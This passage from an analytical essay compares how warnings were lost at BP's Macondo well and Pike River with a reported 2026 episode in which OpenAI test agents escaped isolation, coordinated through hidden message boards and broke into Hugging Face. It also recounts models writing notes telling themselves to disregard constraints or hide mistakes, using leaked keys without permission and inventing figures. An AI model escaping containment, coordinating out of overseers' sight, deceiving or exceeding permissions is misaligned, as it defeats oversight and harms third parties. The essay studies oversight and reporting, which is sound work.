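In April 2010, seven months before the explosion at Pike River, BP was finishing an exploration well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. It had hired the rig, Deepwater Horizon, and most of the crew from Transocean, a drilling contractor. On 20 April the crew was sealing the well so that BP could return to it later. To check the seal, they reduced the pressure in the well and watched for anything flowing in. Two pipes that should have shown the same pressure showed different pressures, but the crew treated the test as a pass. They then replaced heavy drilling fluid with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. The rig sank, and oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months.

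A group of visiting executives was on the rig that day, partly to celebrate its excellent injury record.

BP's managers in the Gulf tracked safety with a set of figures known as the Maroon Book. The 2009 edition reported injury rates, leaks and spills. It also had rows for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risks and follow-up to those assessments, but those rows contained no numbers. No row covered kicks, the unwanted flows of oil or gas into a well that are usually the first sign of a blowout. After Texas City, BP introduced a quarterly Orange Book, which went to senior executives and the board. It used the same kinds of figures for BP's exploration and production worldwide and set no targets.

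Transocean relied heavily on cards that every worker on its rigs had to fill in each day, describing something safe or unsafe that a colleague had done. Some workers told the Chemical Safety Board that they had seen people lose their jobs over a bad card, and others had been reluctant to write them. The daily quota also produced many trivial observations, and safety meetings dealt with the number of cards instead of their content. Even honest cards would mostly have recorded things workers could see, such as a man without safety glasses, and they could not see a failing seal at the bottom of a well.

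In September 2009 Transocean's president told senior managers that he was "not convinced at all" that the company had the right safety metrics, because they were all incident figures that had nothing to do with preventing accidents. At the time of the blowout, the company's bonus formula still weighted financial results at 70 per cent and safety at 20 per cent. The safety portion was based on the injury rate, a score for how severe incidents could have been, and a count of dangerous dropped objects. Transocean later disclosed bonuses for the year the Deepwater Horizon sank, which it described as its best ever in safety.

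BP's drilling managers were under pressure to save money. A former vice president described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose significantly. His successor had targets for costs but none for process safety.

The clearest lost warning was a near miss on the same well, Macondo, where the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond to a kick on 8 March 2010. BP's rules required staff to report the kick in its electronic incident system and investigate it, but nobody did either. One of the BP supervisors on the rig later said that people in the deepwater Gulf did not normally report such events, and that he had not known of the rule. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) describes another near miss, in December 2009, whose lessons might have helped the crew.

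At Pike River, people wrote warnings and managers failed to pass them on. At Macondo, information was mostly lost earlier, and a dangerous event, the March kick, never led to a written warning. BP's own system had no record of the kick, so a director in London would have had to be very inquisitive to find out about it.

The evidence about BP's directors is thinner than the evidence about Pike's. The New Zealand commission questioned Pike's chairman at length, whereas the Chemical Safety Board's analysis of BP's board relies mainly on public records, such as annual reports, with some court testimony and internal documents. It shows fairly well which figures the directors received, but not what they asked about those figures.

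### Why the reforms after Texas City did not prevent it

BP had responded to Texas City by hiring a process safety expert to advise the board, giving the directors' safety committee more authority and writing new safety rules for all its operations, the Operating Management System. If lessons transfer easily anywhere, they should do so within a company that learned them from its own accident and promised its shareholders to apply them.

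Part of the explanation is that the rules arrived too late. BP announced the system in 2006 and began introducing it widely in 2008. By the end of 2009 it had reached 47 of 54 exploration and production sites, but drilling teams in the Gulf were only starting to use it. BP therefore assessed Macondo with a tool from 2001 that defined risk largely as a threat to the project's objectives. The assessment rated a well control problem as "medium", with a likely cost of $1–3 million. That rating assumed BP would lose the well, not that the well would blow out, and BP planned no further precautions on the basis of it. BP later agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement. Its supervisors on the Gulf rigs received training in the new drilling rules on 14 and 15 April 2010, less than a week before the explosion.

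The reforms also largely did not extend to contractors. In January 2010 BP identified blowouts as one of its two highest major accident risks in the Gulf and put the Deepwater Horizon, which Transocean owned, in the high-risk category. But BP did its special studies of such risks only for rigs it owned, and it owned one drilling rig in the Gulf. A document meant to connect BP's safety system to Transocean's listed six topics, five of which concerned personal safety. The contract already included some process safety requirements, but they would take effect only when it came up for renewal in September 2010. In May 2008 BP's drilling leaders had seen a detailed proposal for sharing responsibility with contractors, but the Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP pursued it.

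After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety. BP followed the recommendation only in part, hiring an adviser for five years instead. When Macondo blew out, no outside director had that experience, and no outside member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. Appointing the recommended director might not have filled the gap in drilling knowledge, since a refinery expert would not necessarily know what to ask about a well.

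It is unclear how much had changed even at Texas City. BP reported a 90 per cent fall in major incidents in its refining division since 2005. But when the US workplace safety regulator inspected the refinery again in 2009, it found 439 wilful violations. Both figures could be accurate, because a plant can go several years without a major incident while its hazards remain.

A defender of the reforms could fairly reply that Macondo doesn't prove they would have failed, because they hadn't reached the rig. But the case does show that the remedy was harder to spread than the cause. Cost pressure and reliance on injury rates were already common in drilling, so nobody had to bring them from the refineries to the Gulf. *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes the same reliance on injury rates among other companies, trade associations and regulators.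 The remedy needed new contracts, training and software for each part of the business, and five years was not enough to put them all in place.

### What a second channel can add

Small losses at each level of management can add up to stop most warnings from reaching the board, even if no single manager is especially bad at the job. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has to pass through four levels, and each passes it on with a probability of 0.7. If the levels act independently, the warning reaches the board with a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

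A direct channel to the board, such as an auditor or a confidential line for staff, gives the warning a second route. If that channel also works 70 per cent of the time and fails independently of the first route, the probability that both fail is 0.76 × 0.30, or about 23 per cent. The board would then hear the warning about 77 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as without the direct channel.

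Most of the gain depends on the two routes being independent. Suppose both start with the same step, such as a deputy deciding whether to write a report, and the deputy writes one 70 per cent of the time. If the deputy doesn't write it, neither the other three levels nor the direct channel can pass it on, so the board's chance of hearing the warning falls from 77 to about 56 per cent.

In the extreme case, everyone recognises the same 70 per cent of warnings. Any warning that passes one level then passes them all, so the chain alone delivers 70 per cent. The direct channel adds nothing, because the people who run it overlook the same warnings as the managers. This could easily happen if both groups had the same training and looked at the same injury figures.

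The real filters at Pike River were probably linked in this way. If each of the 21 reports of explosive methane had had an independent 24 per cent chance of reaching the board, the chance of at least one getting through would have been more than 99 per cent. Dow's evidence suggests that few or none did. A common cause seems more likely than 21 separate failures, and the obvious candidate is that Pike treated such reports as routine matters for the site. Stewart and Hawcroft examined the mine independently, but their reports went to managers, so their findings had to reach the board through the same chain as everything else.

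The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* recommends several more direct ways for warnings to reach directors of offshore oil companies. Directors should visit sites regularly and hear of process safety incidents as they happen. One director should champion process safety and raise it at every meeting, and at least one should have relevant training. A site visit's value depends on who chooses what the directors see. Pike's directors visited the mine, where the health and safety manager gave presentations to the committee.

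### What inquiries cannot show

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, but they rarely examine the internal documents of companies that had none. The evidence for the six filters, including Turner's 84 reports, therefore comes almost entirely from companies that failed. If nine out of ten mining companies had a safety committee that seldom met, finding one at Pike River would explain very little. Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because a warning looks much clearer to an investigator who knows which of hundreds of reports mattered.

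The same objection applies to the refineries that won safety awards before they exploded. To show that the awards were worthless as a guide, someone would also have to count the winners that did not explode. The argument against relying on the injury rate still holds, because it depends mainly on what the rate leaves out. The arguments against a committee that doesn't meet, or a chairman who waits for managers to come to him, depend more on the examples.

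Some evidence comes from companies that were not selected for having had a disaster. In 2012 and 2013, regulators from several countries carried out eleven audits of drilling rigs in the North Sea, though they did not examine the companies' boards. The Chemical Safety Board reports that performance measures often concerned drilling progress and hardly mentioned well control, and that penalties for slow drilling were common. The documents linking operators' safety systems to contractors' varied in quality, and the people they affected had not checked them properly. Macondo had some of the same weaknesses, which suggests that they are widespread and that most rigs with them do not blow up in any given year.

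The board's guidance also cites a global survey of executives by the consultancy DuPont Sustainable Solutions, in which process safety was among the subjects that boards discussed least. That would make the boards of BP and Pike less unusual than the inquiries might suggest. But a survey of how often directors discuss a danger doesn't show whether they would hear of one.

Ceres, a group that works with investors on environmental risks, compared what the ten largest listed oil and gas companies told shareholders about deepwater drilling in their annual filings for 2010. It rated none of them excellent, and it rated BP's disclosures good in four of five categories. But BP had improved its disclosures after the blowout, and what a company tells shareholders is poor evidence of what its managers tell directors in private.

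The head of Britain's safety regulator praised the board of Scottish Power, an energy company that reviews process safety every month at each level from the plant to the directors. She credited the board's commitment with improving safety and profits. But this is a single example, chosen by a regulator because it looked good, just as inquiries choose companies that look bad. Research on high-reliability organisations has a similar weakness, since it began with operators that had avoided disaster.

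A fair comparison would ask the same questions of the boards of about fifty refiners or mining companies, whatever their accident records, and then follow the companies for years. Researchers would need access to board papers so they could compare them with what engineers at the plants believed. Few companies would welcome this, and major accidents are so rare that even fifty companies might not have enough of them to support a conclusion. The researchers would probably have to count near misses instead, but companies where warnings don't reach the board also fail to record near misses.

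## Whether warnings are lost the same way inside AI developers

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents, models that work through tasks on a computer by themselves, got out of a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for about eight weeks. The company later gave dates for many of these signs in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and in a longer technical report. Outsiders can therefore trace warnings through an AI developer much as investigators traced them through BP, though the two documents give little evidence of what reached the board.

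### Eight weeks of signs

OpenAI switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could hack at their best, and relied on isolation to contain them. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks. But they could reach an internal store of software packages, and during training runs in May agents began leaving each other notes there. By 26 May some had also used the store to get onto the internet.

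Around that date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. The company does not identify the team or say whether its members told anyone.

Security staff came across the same activity a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted them to scanning inside the research network, according to OpenAI's technical report. They traced the scanning to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

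The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a second board.

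Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the second board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff did not work out that their own models were probably responsible until 20 July, when, after a new alert, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI made this public the next day.

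The company lists "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the causes.

Almost all of this history comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study the agents' behaviour, but their remit did not cover the company's own investigation and response. According to Fortune (2026), they could examine the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period officially began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not look into the late-May sighting. New Zealand's Royal Commission, by contrast, could question Pike River's chairman about what he had heard and when.

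### The six filters at OpenAI

The best-supported filter is specialist knowledge that stays split between units, and its verdict is "documented". One team saw agents using the store as a message board in May, and responders described the same behavior on 27 June. Eight days later, leaders at the same company ran a response to trouble in that store without knowing the message board existed. Each of the three groups had part of the information.

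OpenAI's explanation is close to Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist. A security engineer looking at the store on 5 July would naturally have seen a compromised server, which is a familiar problem with a standard fix. Someone who studied model behaviour might have seen agents cooperating against their instructions, which rebuilding the server would not stop.

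Reports about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, raise the same concern about future warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web admits that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but says the division of work by subject is not in dispute.

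The change came too late to have contributed to the break-in. It could make the next warning easier to miss if one group holds the evidence about hacking and another holds the evidence about self-improvement. But it could also help, because the people who assess a model would work closer to the people who build it, and a central safety team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. The evidence should still come together with Jain and the Safety Advisory Group.

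The evidence of production pressure comes from press reports. The New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the version of the article carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed.

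OpenAI's reply appears only in a machine-written summary on the Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times article. According to the summary, the company said it was committed to safety and promised to act promptly on reported problems. That seems to address the two employees' complaints less well than a complaint from outside researchers, who said in the same article that OpenAI had at first disregarded the security flaws they found.

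This case also counts as "documented" because reporters saw the messages, though the evidence is one newspaper's account of a few emails. The warning seems to have identified a real weakness, since OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the break-in. But nobody outside the company knows how many other worried emails the executives received that spring, or how many of those proved groundless, so the warning may look more convincing in hindsight than it did at the time.

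These employees spoke up, unlike the managers at BP and Pike River who kept bad news to themselves, and the people who heard them were the ones under pressure. This gives the power view some support, because better information had already reached people who could have acted on it. It is unknown whether the information went any further. Executives who have decided that a concern should not delay a release have little reason to raise it with the board.

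Normalization of deviance is plausible. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI calls cheating on tests a common problem in training and evaluation. When its staff reviewed the training records after the break-in, they found that agents had probed surrounding systems more and more often as training went on. People who see a model look for shortcuts every week may stop thinking each new case is worth reporting.

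The decision of 27 June may have a simpler explanation, however. ExploitGym tests hacking, and hackers scan networks, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended. NASA engineers had years to get used to eroded seals, but the published record on OpenAI contains one clear decision to let a known irregularity continue, and the company has not published its reasoning. To establish normalization, an investigator would need a series of earlier alerts and evidence that staff had reacted less to each one.

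The nearest counterpart to the injury rate is OpenAI's choice of what to monitor. The company already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary language while working. They covered most of its employees' use of AI for coding and many of its main training runs, and its commercial products had further protections. None of this covered the hacking tests, where models ran with reduced safeguards. Not For Private Gain finds a similar gap in OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework applies to models the company uses internally, but its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and European law, is largely about models it releases.

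Like BP, OpenAI monitored some dangers well but barely monitored a worse one. Witnesses said that BP executives held back because the injury rate was improving, but no comparable evidence has emerged that a particular number reassured anyone at OpenAI. Until such evidence emerges, the verdict on misleading measures is "plausible".

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates what the tools would have done in July, because engineers have since tuned them to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident.

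There is no public evidence that reports became milder as they moved up the company. Showing this would require comparing several versions of the same report, as the Baker Panel did with some of BP's. OpenAI has not published what the May team wrote, if anything, or what the on-call staff told their managers in June. Its two public accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly. In the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the summary they "should have". The change of word alters the meaning, but it is not evidence about the messages between staff and executives.

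There is also no evidence that directors of AI developers took silence for good news, as John Dow did at Pike River. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had often asked for more information before a final review. Below board level, OpenAI says it restarted the tests in July because it had made repairs, not because the agents had gone quiet.

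### Warnings that got through

On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), internal tests had led the company to expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It announced a further pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass what OpenAI describes as a "blocking" alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use it.

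OpenAI said on 26 August that its frontier research had suffered significant delays and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff checked on a smaller scale how its models behaved. It had restarted the run by 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. In Astra's case, then, people with the power to slow a valuable product did so after the testers' worrying result reached them.

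All these decisions followed the break-in, when the whole company, reporters and legislators were paying attention. BP's executives also paid attention to process safety in the years after Texas City. A better test of OpenAI's reporting will be whether it still works after two or three quiet years.

Unlike the lost warnings, the ones that got through came from tests before release, which have a date, an owner, a decision that depends on the result, and somebody who has to sign off. The team that saw the message board in May found it during runs not tied to a release, and nobody had asked them to look for it. AI developers may be fairly good at reporting upward the answers to questions they have already thought to ask, and much worse at reporting surprises. The evidence for this is a handful of events at one company, though the warning from the unreported kick at Macondo was lost in a similar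 way.

Staff at OpenAI have also taken warnings straight to the directors, which gives managers no chance to filter them. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI told its board members and employees that April, but not the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets (Fortune, 2024).

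Aschenbrenner lost his job the following spring. He said that OpenAI had dismissed him for leaking other information and that the decision was politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". Either way, a colleague thinking of writing to the board would have noticed that he had raised concerns and then lost his job.

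### Between the executives and the board

Nearly all the publicly known warnings that were lost at OpenAI were lost before they reached the directors. The May sighting did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. As far as outsiders can tell, the June alert went no further than the on-call staff. The two employees' emails got as far as top executives.

Much less is known about the last step. OpenAI says that the teams dealing with the break-in reported regularly to executives, and that the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, in which the Safety and Security Committee provides oversight for the board. This describes what happened after 20 July. Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures, and calls on OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on its mission.

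The group also gives reasons to doubt that directors could have found out for themselves. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company, although the foundation has hired people to give away money. More encouragingly, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance. But those requests concerned releases, which were already scheduled for review, and the models mainly responsible for the break-in were never meant for release.

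The timing of board meetings alone could have kept the directors from hearing the warnings before the attack. If a board meets every 91 days, on dates unrelated to events in the laboratory, the chance that a meeting fell in the 46 days between 26 May and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July is 46/91, or about 50 per cent. The chance is about 15 per cent for the 14 days from the alert of 27 June, and under 7 per cent for the 6 days from the response of 5 July. Even if no manager had softened or withheld anything, a board that relied on its regular papers would probably have learned of the June alert after the attack.

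For an AI developer's board, it matters a great deal which events require someone to call a director between meetings. OpenAI has described how staff will escalate signs of misalignment, including which teams must respond and who can stop a run, but it has not said when the directors must be told.

### Other developers

OpenAI is easier to criticise than its competitors because of what it has disclosed. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated. It calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Knowing that an incident happened does not show who saw it coming, so to compare Anthropic or Meta with OpenAI on that point, we would need a similar dated account of what their staff noticed and whom they told.

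Axios reported that Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue without slowing down. Its executives may have had good evidence for this, but a company whose warnings were getting lost would sound equally confident, so the statement doesn't show whether warnings were reaching them.

In 2024, one current and one former Google DeepMind employee signed an open letter calling for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Their signatures hint that some staff there did not trust the internal routes for raising concerns, though two signatures from a large laboratory are weak evidence. Most of the other signatories had worked at OpenAI, and NZ Herald reports that several people still employed there endorsed the letter anonymously for fear of retaliation.

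Written policies allow a more even comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some of the criteria covered risk governance, which includes risk officers, escalation, audit and board oversight. Five leading developers scored low, though Anthropic did better than the rest.

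| Developer | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Management risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic and xAI scored 50 per cent on escalation procedures, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 per cent or less. Anthropic also makes an unusually specific commitment to give summaries of its evaluation results to its directors and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in its governance.

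These figures measure what companies have promised, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A good score therefore seems to be poor evidence that a warning will get through. xAI scores respectably for escalation because it lists its responses to an incident in fair detail, but it leaves each one to its own discretion. OpenAI came second among these five for governance, yet the May and June signs were lost there. Google DeepMind, on the other hand, could have excellent procedures that it has never described.

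The study offers some support for the view that industrial lessons transfer. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its peers would score 75 per cent for governance, against a median of 20 per cent, but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still need to invent methods for analysing AI risk. If so, an AI developer could copy how a well-run refiner passes warnings upwards, even if it had to work out for itself which risks warrant a warning.

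### Ways around the filters

Internal audit is the remedy with the longest record outside AI, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, and Anthropic received 25 per cent for committing to some form of independent review.

An audit might well have helped at OpenAI. An auditor who asked in early June which tests were running without monitors would have found the gap, even without understanding the agents. The two employees had made roughly the same complaint, but an auditor's version would have gone to a committee of directors instead of to executives with a release date to meet. An auditor would have been less likely to find the message board. Auditors tend to begin with a company's own records, and if the May team never filed a report, there would have been nothing for them to find. They also plan their work over months, and the whole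 affair took eight weeks.

SB 53, a California law now in force, creates a second route by requiring the largest frontier developers to have an anonymous reporting channel for certain employees. The California Legislature limits the channel to cases where the employee believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report implicates, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

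No engineer at Texas City or Pike River had a reporting channel like this. A manager who receives a report may still answer it badly, but cannot lawfully keep it from the board. The monthly updates also make it harder for managers to let a complaint lapse, as Pike River's managers did with reports of methane. If the two OpenAI employees had used the channel and their concern had qualified, the directors should have seen both the warning and the executives' reply about release dates.

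The law helps less when people do not realise what they have seen. OpenAI says that the significance of the message board was not apparent in May, and someone who finds an agent's behaviour only odd cannot claim in good faith that it is a specific and substantial danger. Sharing reports quarterly can also cause the same delays as meeting quarterly. A report made on 27 June might not have reached the directors until September.

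LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that only a select group of employees can use the channel to report catastrophic risks, although all employees can most likely use it to report a breach of the law. Contractors, who often do risky work at refineries and on drilling rigs, were removed from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The analysis also lists a change that narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to events that cause harm, which leaves out near misses of those kinds.

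Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. But Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like those at OpenAI. OpenAI was planning a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment incidents. It will be hard to judge how much employees use the internal channel, but California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

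OpenAI's main remedy depends less on people speaking up. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers when a model does something that looks dangerous or misaligned. For the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test carried on because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would be expected to pause it after such an alert unless they could show that nothing was wrong. Barkett and colleagues say competition usually reverses this burden of proof. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

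This removes several human filters from the start of the chain, where Macondo and OpenAI both lost their clearest warning signs. It also makes the company depend heavily on one instrument. Fortune reported that OpenAI's own tests found Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. If later models continue in that direction, there will be fewer alarms even if the models behave no better, and directors who see only the number of alarms won't be able to tell whether behaviour has improved.

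## What boards learn when disasters are rare or have not happened

Oil company directors who see a reassuring safety figure can compare it with what happened elsewhere. After the Texas City explosion, investigators tested the refinery's instruments and published what BP's managers had told each other. After Pike River, a royal commission questioned the chairman, and New Zealand passed a workplace safety law that requires directors to keep themselves informed about their company's hazards. Directors who believe that few injuries mean a safe plant can now read several hundred pages on how that belief contributed to disasters.

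Directors of AI developers have nothing comparable to read. No investigator has traced a disaster of that size to the failure of a frontier model, so nobody can say which of today's odd test results are warnings, as the leaks at Texas City were. If industrial boards improve only after fatal disasters and public inquiries, AI boards have had nothing to make them improve, and the first AI disaster could kill far more people than a refinery fire.

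But hardly any industrial board learns from a disaster of its own.

### How little one board sees

Suppose a refinery has a major accident once every 1,000 years of operation, on average. A board that oversees five refineries for ten years, as BP's might have done in the United States, oversees 50 plant-years of operation. It has about a 95 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰) of seeing no major accident in that time.

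Real directors don't know the accident rate and have to infer it from the record. If the chance of a major accident is p per plant-year, the probability of a clean record over 50 plant-years is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 6 per cent. So directors with a clean record can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 6 per cent a year. A 6 per cent rate is sixty times the rate assumed here and would mean a major accident at one of the five refineries about every three years.

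A decade without a disaster is only weak evidence that a company is safe. If another company's refineries were ten times as dangerous, it would still have a 60 per cent chance of going a decade without one. A director who at first thought their company equally likely to be the safe kind or the dangerous kind should be only about 61 per cent sure, after a decade without a disaster, that it was the safe kind.

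The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer. After twenty releases without a catastrophe, its board can rule out only a risk above about 14 per cent per release, at the same confidence. Even that assumes every release is equally risky.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that organisations with few cases to learn from can learn more from each one by studying it in great detail, including decisions that turned out not to matter, and by collecting conflicting interpretations of it. They argued that organisations can also learn from events that nearly happened and from imagined ones.

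March and his colleagues saw that learning from rare disasters and near misses can easily go wrong. Everyone in an organisation may agree on what an event meant and still be mistaken. When two airliners narrowly miss each other, for example, this is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots and controllers know how to prevent them.

### What older industries have instead

Industrial directors mostly learn from accidents at other companies. At one major accident per 1,000 plant-years, an industry with 150 refineries would have one about every seven years, which is often enough to accumulate cases. Since 2010 American refiners have also had a common standard for counting process safety events, published by their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute. It has four tiers, with serious releases at the top and signs of weakness such as overdue inspections at the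 bottom. A board can therefore compare its company with others on a better measure than the injury rate.

Independent investigators supply much of the detail. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can demand documents and testimony, and neither needs the company's approval for its conclusions.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could safely fly and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which the regulator funds. NASA's staff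 remove identifying details from the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

Boards can learn more from near misses because they are much more common than major accidents. Suppose 100 occur for every major accident. The safe company's five refineries would then have about five in ten years and the dangerous company's about 50, a difference directors would notice. But a board sees only the near misses that staff report. If staff at the safe company report all of theirs and staff at the dangerous company report one in ten, both boards see about five. The kick at Macondo in March 2010, for example, never entered BP's incident system.

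### What AI developers have begun to disclose

In May 2026 METR published what it calls the first industry-wide assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or covering their tracks. The assessment is the closest thing AI has to pooled accident data. METR has since called on companies to log such incidents systematically.

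OpenAI began to publish incidents regularly only after outsiders had embarrassed it. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents had used it to coordinate, as they later used the message board in the Hugging Face attack. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of edits at 15,000 and reports that two researchers found them just by searching the open web.

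The episode dated from May, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed did not clearly require it to report the episode, because the code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm. California's SB 53 has a similar gap.

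On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six cases. Forlini (2026) considers none of them as serious as the Hugging Face attack (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In two cases, models in training wrote notes to their future selves. OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased version of Astra told itself to disregard its normal constraints, while GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to hide mistakes. A third model searched for leaked access keys, used some without permission, and invented earnings figures for a California county when it still could not find the real ones.

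In the remaining cases, models or agents put files or messages where they should not have. Models uploaded files to public websites to have something to cite. Agents in separate training exercises exchanged answers through OpenAI's store of software packages. Agents working together put a workbook on public sites so the others could fetch it, although they had been told to use only local files.

Aviation's reporting system exists to collect events like these, and OpenAI now has a procedure for them. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer.

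The German wiki belonged to someone else, so a repeat of the incident that prompted the framework would probably go on the slower track. The targets also don't apply to cases that nobody flags. OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Forlini and Fried and Sabin date the earliest upload to October 2025, eleven months before the uploads became public.

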